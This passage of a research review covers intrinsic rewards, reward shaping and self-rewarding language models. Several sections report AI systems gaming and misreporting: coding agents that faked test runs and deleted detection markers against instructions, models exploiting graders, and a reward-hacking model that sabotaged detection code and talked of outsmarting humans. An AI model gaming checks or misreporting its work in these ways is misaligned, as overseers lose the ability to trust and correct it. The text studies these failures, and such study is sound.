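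Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from watching. Mentee eventually does at least about as well as its mentor, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, and its safety while exploring depends on the mentor knowing which actions to avoid.

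## Can an intrinsic reward be built that resists exploitation?

Most remedies so far address one exploit each. Subtracting estimated noise stops an agent from collecting reward by watching a noisy television, but not from earning empowerment by scribbling in a notebook. Some researchers seeking a more general defence have tried bonuses that provably leave the best policy unchanged, drives that can give only a limited amount of reward, and rewards selected by automatic search for how well agents learn from them.

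### Bonuses that cancel out

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example of the problem in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward then earns 2 points overall and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point. Without discounting, going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal.

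The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 points for each move away from the goal. A move forward still earns 2 points, but a move back now loses 4 in total, so going forward and back loses 2 points, as it did before the designer changed the reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds this bonus to every move:

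bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up as follows:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

In this telescoping sum, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total after N steps is γᴺΦ_N − Φ₀. The agent cannot change Φ₀, the potential of its starting state. In an endless task, the other term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer can set the final potential to zero. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, −Φ₀, so the best policy is unchanged.

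This *potential-based shaping* is compatible with the impossibility theorem on hackable rewards, because the total reward ranks all policies in the same order as the task reward does. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added bonus may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The guarantee limits what the bonus can do. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that adding this bonus has exactly the same effect on learning as adding the potentials to the agent's initial estimates of future reward. The bonus is therefore a hint about where reward lies. The most helpful potential is the best return achievable from each state, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the task. Ng and colleagues could estimate it roughly from the distance to the goal in one of their grid worlds,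 but a robot exploring an unfamiliar building has no such estimate.

### Paying back curiosity

Curiosity rewards don't fit the original rule, because they depend on the agent's past as well as its current state. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to convert them. The agent receives its curiosity bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program subtracts them all, adjusted for discounting, so that curiosity adds nothing to the return from the whole episode. The program waits until the last step so that an agent that has not yet learned about the deduction will still explore.

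The conversion works for any bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's later actions, so it doesn't work for most empowerment rewards. In two small test environments, it kept agents from settling on a bad policy and sometimes sped up training.

Long episodes are a problem because the deduction that cancels a bonus must grow to offset discounting. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 takes a deduction of 1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, after 100 steps, and about 23,000 after 1,000 steps. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents trained with the method on Montezuma's Revenge never scored a point, though each version was run only once.

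They compared it with other ways of protecting the best policy. All the methods started from random network distillation, which has the side effect of making agents in this game seek out danger, a habit researchers call "dancing with skulls".

- **Generalized Reward Matching (GRM)** deducts each bonus after a fixed delay instead of at the end. The best delay was a single step, and the agents still scored significantly less than agents with the ordinary bonus.
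- **Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES)** reduces the bonus steadily, in this test to zero by the halfway point of training. Agents did well at first, but their scores fell as the bonus ran out and never recovered.
- **ADOPES**, Forbes and colleagues' own method, changes the bonus only where it would make a worse action look better, or a better one look worse. It introduces these corrections gradually. It was the only one of the three to score significantly more than the ordinary bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each).

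ADOPES is an improvement, but its guarantee applies only once training has converged. It also relies on the agent's own estimates of how good each action is. Those estimates are poor early in training, so the method phases in its corrections.

A simpler approach is to adjust the weight of the bonus during training. In 2022, Chen and colleagues introduced EIPO, which raises the weight when the agent needs to explore and lowers it when it doesn't. According to Forbes and colleagues, EIPO needs extra networks and cannot guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

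### Does the guarantee change what agents do?

A theorem about the best policy may not help much in predicting what an agent does if it stops training before finding that policy. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, tested this in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and rooms. They mostly chose worlds that an agent can learn without a bonus, so that they could compare behaviour with and without one. All the agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

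They tested bonuses for rarely visited states, for varied actions and for prediction errors, each with and without GRM. They recorded the share of time each trained agent spent on each square and added up the differences from an agent trained without a bonus. A score of 0 means the two agents split their time identically, and 2 means they had no squares in common. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the plain bonus and the second is for the bonus with GRM.

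| Bonus | Key and door | Empty room | Four rooms | Red and blue doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Varied actions | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.55 |
| Prediction error | 0.31 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

GRM brought agents closer to ordinary behaviour in only 5 of the 12 cases. Two agents trained without a bonus would also differ somewhat, so the smaller gaps mean little. A larger difference isn't always bad either, since some of the agents that differed most in the empty room took a more direct route to the goal than the ordinary agent.

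The bonuses helped most where reward was hardest to find. In a larger world with a key and a door, only agents with a visit-count bonus learned the task, in 4 of 10 runs without GRM and 6 of 10 with it. In the four-room world, five of the six agents with bonuses earned less on average than the agent without one, apparently because they kept exploring instead of heading for the goal.

*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) reports a similar harm in another MiniGrid world. In the smallest version, where agents can find the goal without help, the agent did slightly worse with a prediction-error bonus than without one. In larger versions, it spent more and more of its time turning on the spot, because turning kept producing prediction errors. With a version of the bonus based on an estimate of learning progress, the agent avoided most of this and still solved the six-room task.

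### Drives with a cap

A designer can also limit how much there is to gain from the bonus, rather than cancelling it. Food stops rewarding an animal that has eaten enough, and *homeostatic* rewards imitate this. The agent has a set of needs that grow over time, and it earns reward for reducing them. The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin gave the idea a mathematical form in 2014. Some safety researchers favour bounded goals like these because they give an agent less reason to go to extremes.

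Metoyer tested one in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. The agent had three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, by picking things up and by opening doors. Each need could range from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. The *drive* is the sum of their squares, and the reward is the amount by which it falls:

reward = drive before the step − drive after it

At the start, the drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. If the agent immediately picks up a key, its need to grasp drops from 0.5 to 0 and it earns about 0.25. The needs grow a little at every step, which gives negative reward. The rewards telescope, as in potential-based shaping, so the total for an episode is the starting drive minus the final drive. This total can never exceed 0.75, however long the episode lasts.

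Metoyer looked for two kinds of exploit. *Farming* means repeating a rewarded event in the world, such as dropping a key and picking it up again. *Wireheading* means tampering with the reward signal or its inputs, such as pressing a button that sets all the needs to zero.

The cap makes farming pointless, because each new pick-up only wins back what the agent lost while the need was growing. Some agents farmed anyway. In a world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, 18 of 20 agents farmed when a need took 30 steps to grow from 0 to 1, and none of 20 did when it took 160 steps. Agents whose needs grew even faster also farmed, and they ended with a negative total from their needs because they kept relieving one need while the other two stayed high.

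Farming almost disappeared in a second world, and also when Metoyer turned off a common step that rescales the learning signal. The cap still affected how much an agent could collect. With an uncapped bonus for the same kinds of event, all 20 agents farmed, picking things up about 297 times per episode and collecting about 77 points.

### A button that satisfies every need

For the wireheading test, Metoyer took an action that normally does nothing and made it reset all three needs. Across four settings of the first world, agents learned the task in 2 of 80 runs with this action available and 71 of 80 without it. In the second world, they learned it in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

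Metoyer then charged the agent for each press. The table shows the results for one setting of the first world.

| Needs | Button | Runs that learned the task | Steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 11 of 20 | – |
| Yes | None | 20 of 20 | – |
| Yes | Free | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| Yes | 0.01 per press | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| Yes | 0.1 per press | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| Yes | 1 per press | 20 of 20 | 0% |

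The needs helped the agent greatly until it could satisfy them directly by pressing a button. It then did worse than an agent with no needs. When pressing the button carried a penalty of 0.1, agents succeeded at the task in every run, although they learned more slowly than they did without a button. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 would succeed with that penalty.

To set such a penalty, a designer has to know that the button exists and apply the penalty in a way the agent can't also reset. Both were easy here because Metoyer built the button.

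### A failure of the learner

The agents pressed the button even though they could have earned more reward by also reaching the goal. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75, because the task then gives no reward and the reward from needs is capped. Metoyer worked out good solutions for 200 random layouts of the first world. On every one, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and also reaching the goal. The trained agents averaged about 0.7, less than half of that.

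The trained agents had not learned to press the button over and over either. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press it on 14% of steps, and in two of the four settings the trained agents pressed it less often than that. Their overall behaviour was close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17% of them.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but has not tested it. In a full-length episode of 640 steps, an agent acting at random would press the button about 91 times. That would keep its needs low and earn nearly all of the 0.75 without any learning. The agent's learning signal would then consist mostly of small, frequent changes in its needs, which could obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. Almost every agent reached the goal by chance, but few learned to do it reliably.

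This result separates two questions that people often conflate when arguing about safe rewards. One is whether an ideal optimiser would exploit the reward, and the other is whether a real learning algorithm will find the policy that an ideal optimiser would choose. A cap can settle the first question, but it did not help with the second at all. Potential-based shaping has the same limitation. Its theorem still held on Montezuma's Revenge even though the agents with the final deduction scored nothing.

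The evidence comes from one author, two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm. Metoyer barely varied the algorithm's settings, including one that encourages random behaviour and could plausibly matter a lot here. In the study's favour, Metoyer wrote down predictions before the experiments and reported every miss, which affected 9 of the 23 hypotheses. The calculation showing that the agent gains by reaching the goal came after the experiments, but the cap itself follows from simple algebra.

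### Drives found by search

Both approaches so far depend on a designer writing a good formula. Satinder Singh and colleagues proposed treating the reward as something to search for. In their *optimal-reward framework*, the designer has a measure of success, called fitness, and looks for whichever reward produces the fittest agents:

best reward = the r that maximises the average fitness of agents that learn from r

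The best reward for an agent can differ from the fitness measure used to judge it, because real agents have limited time and ability. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may never learn anything, whereas one also rewarded for picking up keys may reach it. Hunger is a roughly similar case, since it evolved because it helps animals survive and reproduce, but it is not itself a measure of their fitness.

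*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether rewards found by search would be more robust. Each candidate reward had four needs, tied to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or opening a box. Each need had a weight, an amount of relief per event and a growth rate, so 12 numbers defined each candidate. An evolutionary search and a random search each tried 120 candidates. Six agents were trained on each candidate, three in each of two worlds, and the candidate's fitness was their average success rate over all of training.

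The evolutionary search's best candidate scored 0.707 at first but 0.587 when Metoyer trained new agents with it. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores would produce such a drop, an effect known as regressional Goodhart. However, the best candidates from the random search scored higher when retested, and Metoyer could not rule out that the two sets of retests differed in difficulty.

The reward that Metoyer selected from the evolutionary search gives the agent credit for the first pick-up, the first drop and the first door or box in each episode. Only the need for new views returns after it has been met. Metoyer then tested this reward in a third world that neither search had used, where the agent has to find a key in a side room and unlock another door. The table gives the success rate averaged over training and the number of runs in which the agent learned the task reliably.

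| Reward in the new world | Average success | Learned the task |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Best from random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Best from evolutionary search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The evolved reward clearly transferred to a new task and beat every other general-purpose reward in the table. The hand-designed needs did much better, but they had knowledge of the task built in. In this world, they rewarded only new views, picking up keys, and opening the door that started locked. The evolved reward is given for opening the first door of any kind, so the agent may use it up on the side room before reaching the locked door. Metoyer offers this as an untested explanation.

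In one of the two worlds used for the search, the hand-designed needs rewarded general events instead and lost their lead, averaging 0.073 compared with 0.349 for the evolved reward. Knowledge of the task may therefore have mattered more than the quality of the formula.

### The exploit the search never saw

Finally, Metoyer gave agents with the evolved reward the same kind of free reset button, which had not existed during the search. In the world with the key, the door and the goal, their average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and only 4 of 20 runs learned the task, down from all 20. Agents with only the task reward averaged 0.286 there, so adding an intrinsic reward that the agent could satisfy by itself was again worse than adding none.

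Metoyer had predicted the collapse from the evolved weights. All four needs start at 0.5, so a press at the beginning of an episode earns a quarter of the sum of the weights:

0.25 × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) ≈ 0.64

That is also the most reward the agent can get from its needs in a whole episode. If the sum had been negative, the first press would have reduced the agent's reward. Nothing in the search favoured such weights, because no agent in it ever had a button to press.

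The second study used the same learning algorithm and the same family of small worlds as the first. It tested transfer on one new task and tested the button in one world. Metoyer published the plan before the search began and again reported the misses. The evolved reward did not beat the one found by random search on either task used for the search, so the study gives little reason to prefer one search method over the other.

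Metoyer recommends including known exploits in the worlds used to search for rewards, so that the search can reject rewards that are vulnerable to them. This would probably have caught the reset-button exploit. It would not help with exploits that nobody has thought of or that only a more capable agent could carry out.

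## What happens when language models set their own tasks and rewards?

The experimenter added the reset button to Metoyer's grid worlds, but a language model that judges its own answers has something similar built in, because one network produces both the answers and the judgement. Researchers have nevertheless trained models on their own judgements since at least 2024, and have let models write the problems they practise on. Both methods reduce the need for people to write problems and answers, which gets harder as models approach expert level.

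### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model on programming puzzles of its own invention. Each puzzle has three parts: a program, an input and the output the program gives. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. One model plays two roles in a loop:

1. As the *proposer*, it reads some of its earlier puzzles and writes a different one.
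2. A Python interpreter runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the puzzle.
3. As the *solver*, the model attempts the puzzle, and Python checks its answer.
4. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and loses points for a wrong or badly formatted one. The proposer's reward depends on p, the solver's success rate over several attempts:

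proposer reward = 1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1

A puzzle that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns the proposer 0.875, while one it gets right half the time earns 0.5. The proposer therefore earns the most from the hardest puzzles the solver can occasionally get right, whereas the learnability score p(1 − p) peaks at a success rate of one half.

The loop began with a single program that returns its input unchanged. "Zero" refers only to this stage of training, because the underlying models had already learned from much human text and code.

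A coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Most of the gain came in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although the model had practised only on code. Larger models gained more, with average scores rising by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion.

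Practice on puzzles with reliable answers seems to have mattered much more than rewarding the proposer for good puzzles. Full training raised the average score of a general 7-billion-parameter model by 7 points, and when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the score still rose by 5.6 points.

Zhao and colleagues also reported what they call an "uh-oh moment". While working on a puzzle, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They saw several such worrying passages and named the lack of safety measures as a limitation. A few passages from a small model are weak evidence about its goals, especially without a count of how often it wrote similar things before training. But the reward depended only on the final answer, so nothing in training discouraged such passages.

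### R-Zero

Python can check a program's output but not the answer to a question written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore did without an outside checker. They made two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the official one. If a is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is:

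Challenger reward = 1 − 2 × |a − ½|

The Challenger receives a reward of 1 for a question on which five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 if eight agree, and 0 if all ten agree. It also loses reward for writing questions that resemble others in the same batch. The Solver then trains on questions where between three and seven answers agree, and receives a reward of 1 whenever it gives the official answer.

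The method's weakness is that it treats a as a success rate, when a only measures how often the Solver's answers agree. The Challenger gets the highest reward for questions that split the Solver's answers, and the majority answer is least trustworthy on those questions. An ambiguous question could split the answers just as much as a hard one.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect by having GPT-4o, a stronger model, answer 200 questions from each of three rounds. The official answers were right 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions had become harder, as intended, but by the third round more than a third of the answers the Solver was learning from were wrong.

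The Solver improved anyway. In the main results, a 4-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9, compared with 45.0 when the Challenger was not trained. In a longer run, the same model peaked at 49.1 after 45 training steps and fell to 46.5 by step 60. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after only 15 steps. All the models declined after their peaks but stayed above their starting scores.

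Later systems extend self-proposed tasks to new kinds of problems. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and *LongZero* (2026) trains models to reason over long texts. In *MM-Zero* (2026), one model invents a visual question, a second writes code to draw the picture, and a third answers the question.

### Rewarding confidence

Another group of methods keeps a fixed list of questions and removes the answers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards a model for its own confidence. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Intuitor's reward, *self-certainty*, measures how far those probabilities are from being equal:

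self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(equal probabilities ‖ model's probabilities)

Suppose there are only four possible tokens. A model that gives each a probability of 25% has a self-certainty of 0. Self-certainty rises to 0.43 if the model gives one token 70% and the others 10% each, and to 2.08 if it gives one token 97% and the others 1% each. The formula doesn't measure whether the favoured token is right. The hope is that models tend to be more confident when they are correct.

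The table compares a 3-billion-parameter model before training with versions that trained on the same mathematics problems under different rewards. All figures are percentages.

| Reward | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
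| Agreement with its most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Confidence (Intuitor) | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding a model for its own confidence came within a few points of rewarding correct answers in mathematics and did better on code, even though the confidence reward doesn't check whether answers are correct. Later studies trained for longer and found that the improvement eventually stops.

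Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tested self-certainty and two related rewards on models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 training steps and then declined, in some cases to below where it started, though a specialised mathematics model kept improving. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, such as putting the answer in the required format. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little or got worse, which fits this explanation. As training continued, the models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark where a model reconsiders.

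### Rewarding agreement

*Majority-vote* training has the model answer each question many times and rewards every answer that matches the most common one. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way, using 32 answers per question. At its best, the method roughly doubled the model's accuracy on three competition benchmarks and, on two of the three training sets, did as well as training on the correct answers.

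On the third set, of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. A version trained on the correct answers kept improving. The collapsed model produced almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. As Shafayat and colleagues point out, this is an optimal policy, because the reward is highest when the model's answers all agree.

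*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that, after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, calculated the correct mass of sugar for a solution, 68.4 grams, and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a wheel after deriving the right formula. Both answers earned the full reward. The model could still do the science, so a test that checked only final answers would have underestimated its ability.

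*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared majority voting with four confidence rewards, tuning each one separately. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. A reward that multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers the product. Rewards that average uncertainty over the tokens led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

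| Study | Reward | When accuracy stopped improving or collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three confidence measures | Decline usually after about 20 steps |
| Huang and colleagues | Agreement, on self-written questions | Decline after 15 to 45 steps, depending on model size |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Agreement, on 17,000 problems | Decline after 400 to 600 steps |
| He and colleagues | Most stable settings found | Collapse at about 1,000 steps |

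The step counts are not directly comparable because the studies used different models and different numbers of questions per step. However, the studies' curves have the same shape, which resembles that of the over-optimisation curves for reward models.

### Why the improvement runs out

He and colleagues explain the pattern as *sharpening*, in which training makes the model more certain of what it already tends to say. In an idealised version of majority-vote training, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant:

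new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% probability rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, whether it is right or wrong. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. When He and colleagues trained a model with a confidence reward on 25 problems, one at a time, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong in only three cases.

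Sharpening can produce early gains because it helps wherever the model's most likely answer is already correct. But it doesn't explain why a model would start giving the same answer to every question, or why training on 128 problems or fewer was stable while training on 512 or more for the same number of steps led to collapse. Training on 32 problems was stable even when He and colleagues chose problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong. The model converged on those wrong answers and still improved on other benchmarks.

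Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on the parameters that problems share. Imagine N questions, each with two possible answers. Two forces act on the model's leaning on any one question:

change in leaning = (η/N) × F(its own leaning) + ηλ² × (average of F over all questions)

F is the pull towards whichever answer the model currently prefers, η is the learning rate, and λ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each question. The first force weakens as N grows because each question gets a smaller share of the training, but the second doesn't because the shared parameters accumulate the pull from every question.

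If the model leans towards one answer on half the questions and the other answer on the rest, the average pull is zero. A chance imbalance then pushes it slightly towards the same answer on every question, and this push grows for as long as most questions are unsettled. With few questions, the model settles on a separate answer to each before the push matters, but with many it settles slowly enough for the push to override its initial leanings.

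In Ding's simulations, collapse began when λ²NG reached about 2.6, where N is the number of questions and G is larger for models that start out less certain. If a model initially gives its preferred answers a probability of 62%, G is about 0.51, which puts the threshold at about 500 questions for λ = 0.1 and about 125 for λ = 0.2. In the simplest version of Ding's model, questions on which the preferred answer already has a probability above 79% resist the shared push altogether.

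Ding also trained a small neural network of the type used in language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The numerical predictions ranked runs by risk, but they underestimated collapse and were right no more often than simply predicting that every run would collapse. Adding a bonus for keeping the overall mix of answers balanced moved the collapse to a different shared pattern, and accuracy still suffered.

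Other fixes change the vote itself. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes Co-Rewarding, which also checks agreement across related questions and uses a second copy of the model that changes slowly. Another method, TTRL-Guard, intervenes when correct answers seem to be disappearing from the votes. The survey concludes that these safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

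Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of questions with known answers to find when performance peaks. This works, but the method was meant to replace human answers, and early stopping still needs some, though far fewer.

### When checking is easier than solving

A model can also grade its work directly. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), Africa and Ting described conditions under which an agent does strictly better by controlling its reward than by doing its task. They then trained two small models on rewards set by the models' own grades. The grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy, most of all in summarisation, where no single answer is correct. Grade inflation shrank when the grades no longer determined the reward.

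Self-grading worked better in an experiment by He and colleagues. Their models played Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A solution can take a long search to find but only a single calculation to check. Around step 200, the reward became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking. The accuracy then recovered, and the model's true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters raised its success rate from just over 60% to more than 80%. A version without instruction tuning improved with only one of the two checking prompts the researchers tried.

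He and colleagues class this as an external reward, although the model did its own checking. The result mainly shows the value of problems that are easy to check. They argue more broadly that compilers and proof checkers stay just as reliable as a model improves, while a model's confidence does not. That is true for checking whether a proof is valid or a program runs, but checking whether the program does what someone wanted usually depends on tests that somebody wrote.

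### An agent that rewrites its own code

The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on such tests. Its name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. These proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries each change and measures the result.

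It evolves coding agents, each made of a fixed language model and the surrounding code that gives it tools and instructions. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats a cycle:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. Have the parent examine its failures and modify its own code.
3. Test the new agent on programming problems.
4. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

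The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions of the system without the archive or without self-modification did worse. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. Novelty search similarly keeps intermediate solutions that a search for the highest score would discard.

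Some agents claimed to have run tests when they had not. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this and scored it with a check that looked for markers in the record of tool use. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the problem. It removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check detected no made-up tool use.

The researchers noticed the exploit because the archive recorded each change. The exploit was a short edit that a person could read. It would have been much harder to inspect if the system had changed the language model's parameters instead of its code.

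### Tasks with exploitable graders

Systems that generate environments have to generate graders too. If a grader accepts something that doesn't solve the task, training will reward it.

Generated graders are often wrong, as R-Zero's official answers and OMNI-EPIC's success check showed. Every error rewards the wrong behaviour or withholds reward from the right one, even when a model cannot exploit it.

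Other studies measure how often models exploit graders that people built. In June 2025, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in less than 1% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the rates differed because the model could see the scoring code in the first set.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in programming problems to contradict the instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version. These results show that capable models often find and exploit flaws in graders, at rates that depend heavily on the task. They don't measure what share of generated training tasks have exploitable graders, because they come from older models on tasks that people wrote or adapted.

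### From reward hacking to wider misalignment

A model trained with an exploitable grader can learn to cheat instead of learning the task. As Metoyer mentions, Denison and colleagues found that language models trained in exploitable environments sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward.

Anthropic researchers reported a broader effect in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues). They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through extra documents or a prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating.

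The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it became worse on every measure of misalignment the researchers used, although they had not trained it to misbehave in any of the ways they measured. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

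After ordinary safety training, which rewards good behaviour in conversations, the model behaved well in that setting but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. That outcome may be worse than an obvious failure, because a developer who tested only conversations would think the problem was solved.

Three remedies worked better:

- **Preventing the cheating**, by fixing the environments or penalising exploits, removed the source of the problem.
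- **More varied safety training**, which included agent tasks as well as conversations, reduced the misalignment.
- ***Inoculation prompting*** told the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated in nearly every case, but misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

The third result suggests that the effect of cheating on a model depends partly on what the model associates with it. The researchers' explanation is that a pretrained model associates cheating with other bad behaviour, so learning to cheat against instructions makes that behaviour more likely. Giving the model permission to cheat weakens the association.

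The researchers made cheating unusually likely by supplying knowledge of how to cheat and selecting vulnerable environments. The experiment therefore shows that reward hacking can spread in this way, but not how often it does so in normal training. With an endless supply of generated tasks, inoculation has the advantage that nobody needs to know which graders are faulty. But when a task can be exploited, the model still trains on the exploit and may never learn the skill the task was meant to teach.

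## Does a search without a stated goal escape Goodhart's law?

A model can exploit a faulty grader because the grader sets a target. Some open-ended searches have no such target, so one might hope that they have nothing to over-optimise.

Variety seems to add a second protection. If a flaw in a simulator let a robot slide along the floor, a search for the fastest robot would soon produce only sliders, while a search that keeps thousands of different gaits would still have most of its collection. Wang and colleagues note in the POET paper that methods encouraging varied behaviour have proved less likely to get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. Novelty search's success in the hard maze is the best-known example.

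Variety helps less when a flaw benefits more kinds of solution. In MAP-Elites, gaits that exploit a flaw fill only one cell of the grid if the flaw helps one kind of gait, but they can fill every cell if it helps all of them.

### The pressure that remains

The first half of the argument is weaker, because every open-ended search still applies explicit incentives. Novelty search favours candidates that are far from earlier ones, and POET rejects courses that fail its minimal criterion. Even a simulated world with no score selects for programs that leave more copies of themselves.

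A novelty distance is still a measure, so Goodhart's law can apply to it. *Meta-Diversity Search in Complex Systems, A Recipe for Artificial Open-Endedness?* (2023) points out that behaviours that look varied under one description may look the same under another. For example, if the description records only where a robot stops, the search could fill its archive with 1,000 stopping places that the robot reaches with the same limp.

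A measure can also become a target without anyone choosing it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave language models a new request along with a memory of past cases and the feedback each had received. In one example, a customer-service agent whose refunds had earned good feedback offered a refund that nobody had asked for. More than 60% of the time across 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models chose actions that had scored well before but harmed the user or the business. The researchers wrote these histories themselves, so the figure doesn't show how often real histories would mislead an agent.

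Removing the goal also makes the designer's influence less direct. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two societies that want the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and what they may tell each other. The centrally controlled society would probably make slow progress, while the open one might publish the design of a weapon. They don't claim to know how to get the benefits of the open society without the risks.

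### Three cases from digital evolution

Researchers who evolve computer programs have seen the effects of this remaining pressure, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of their stories.

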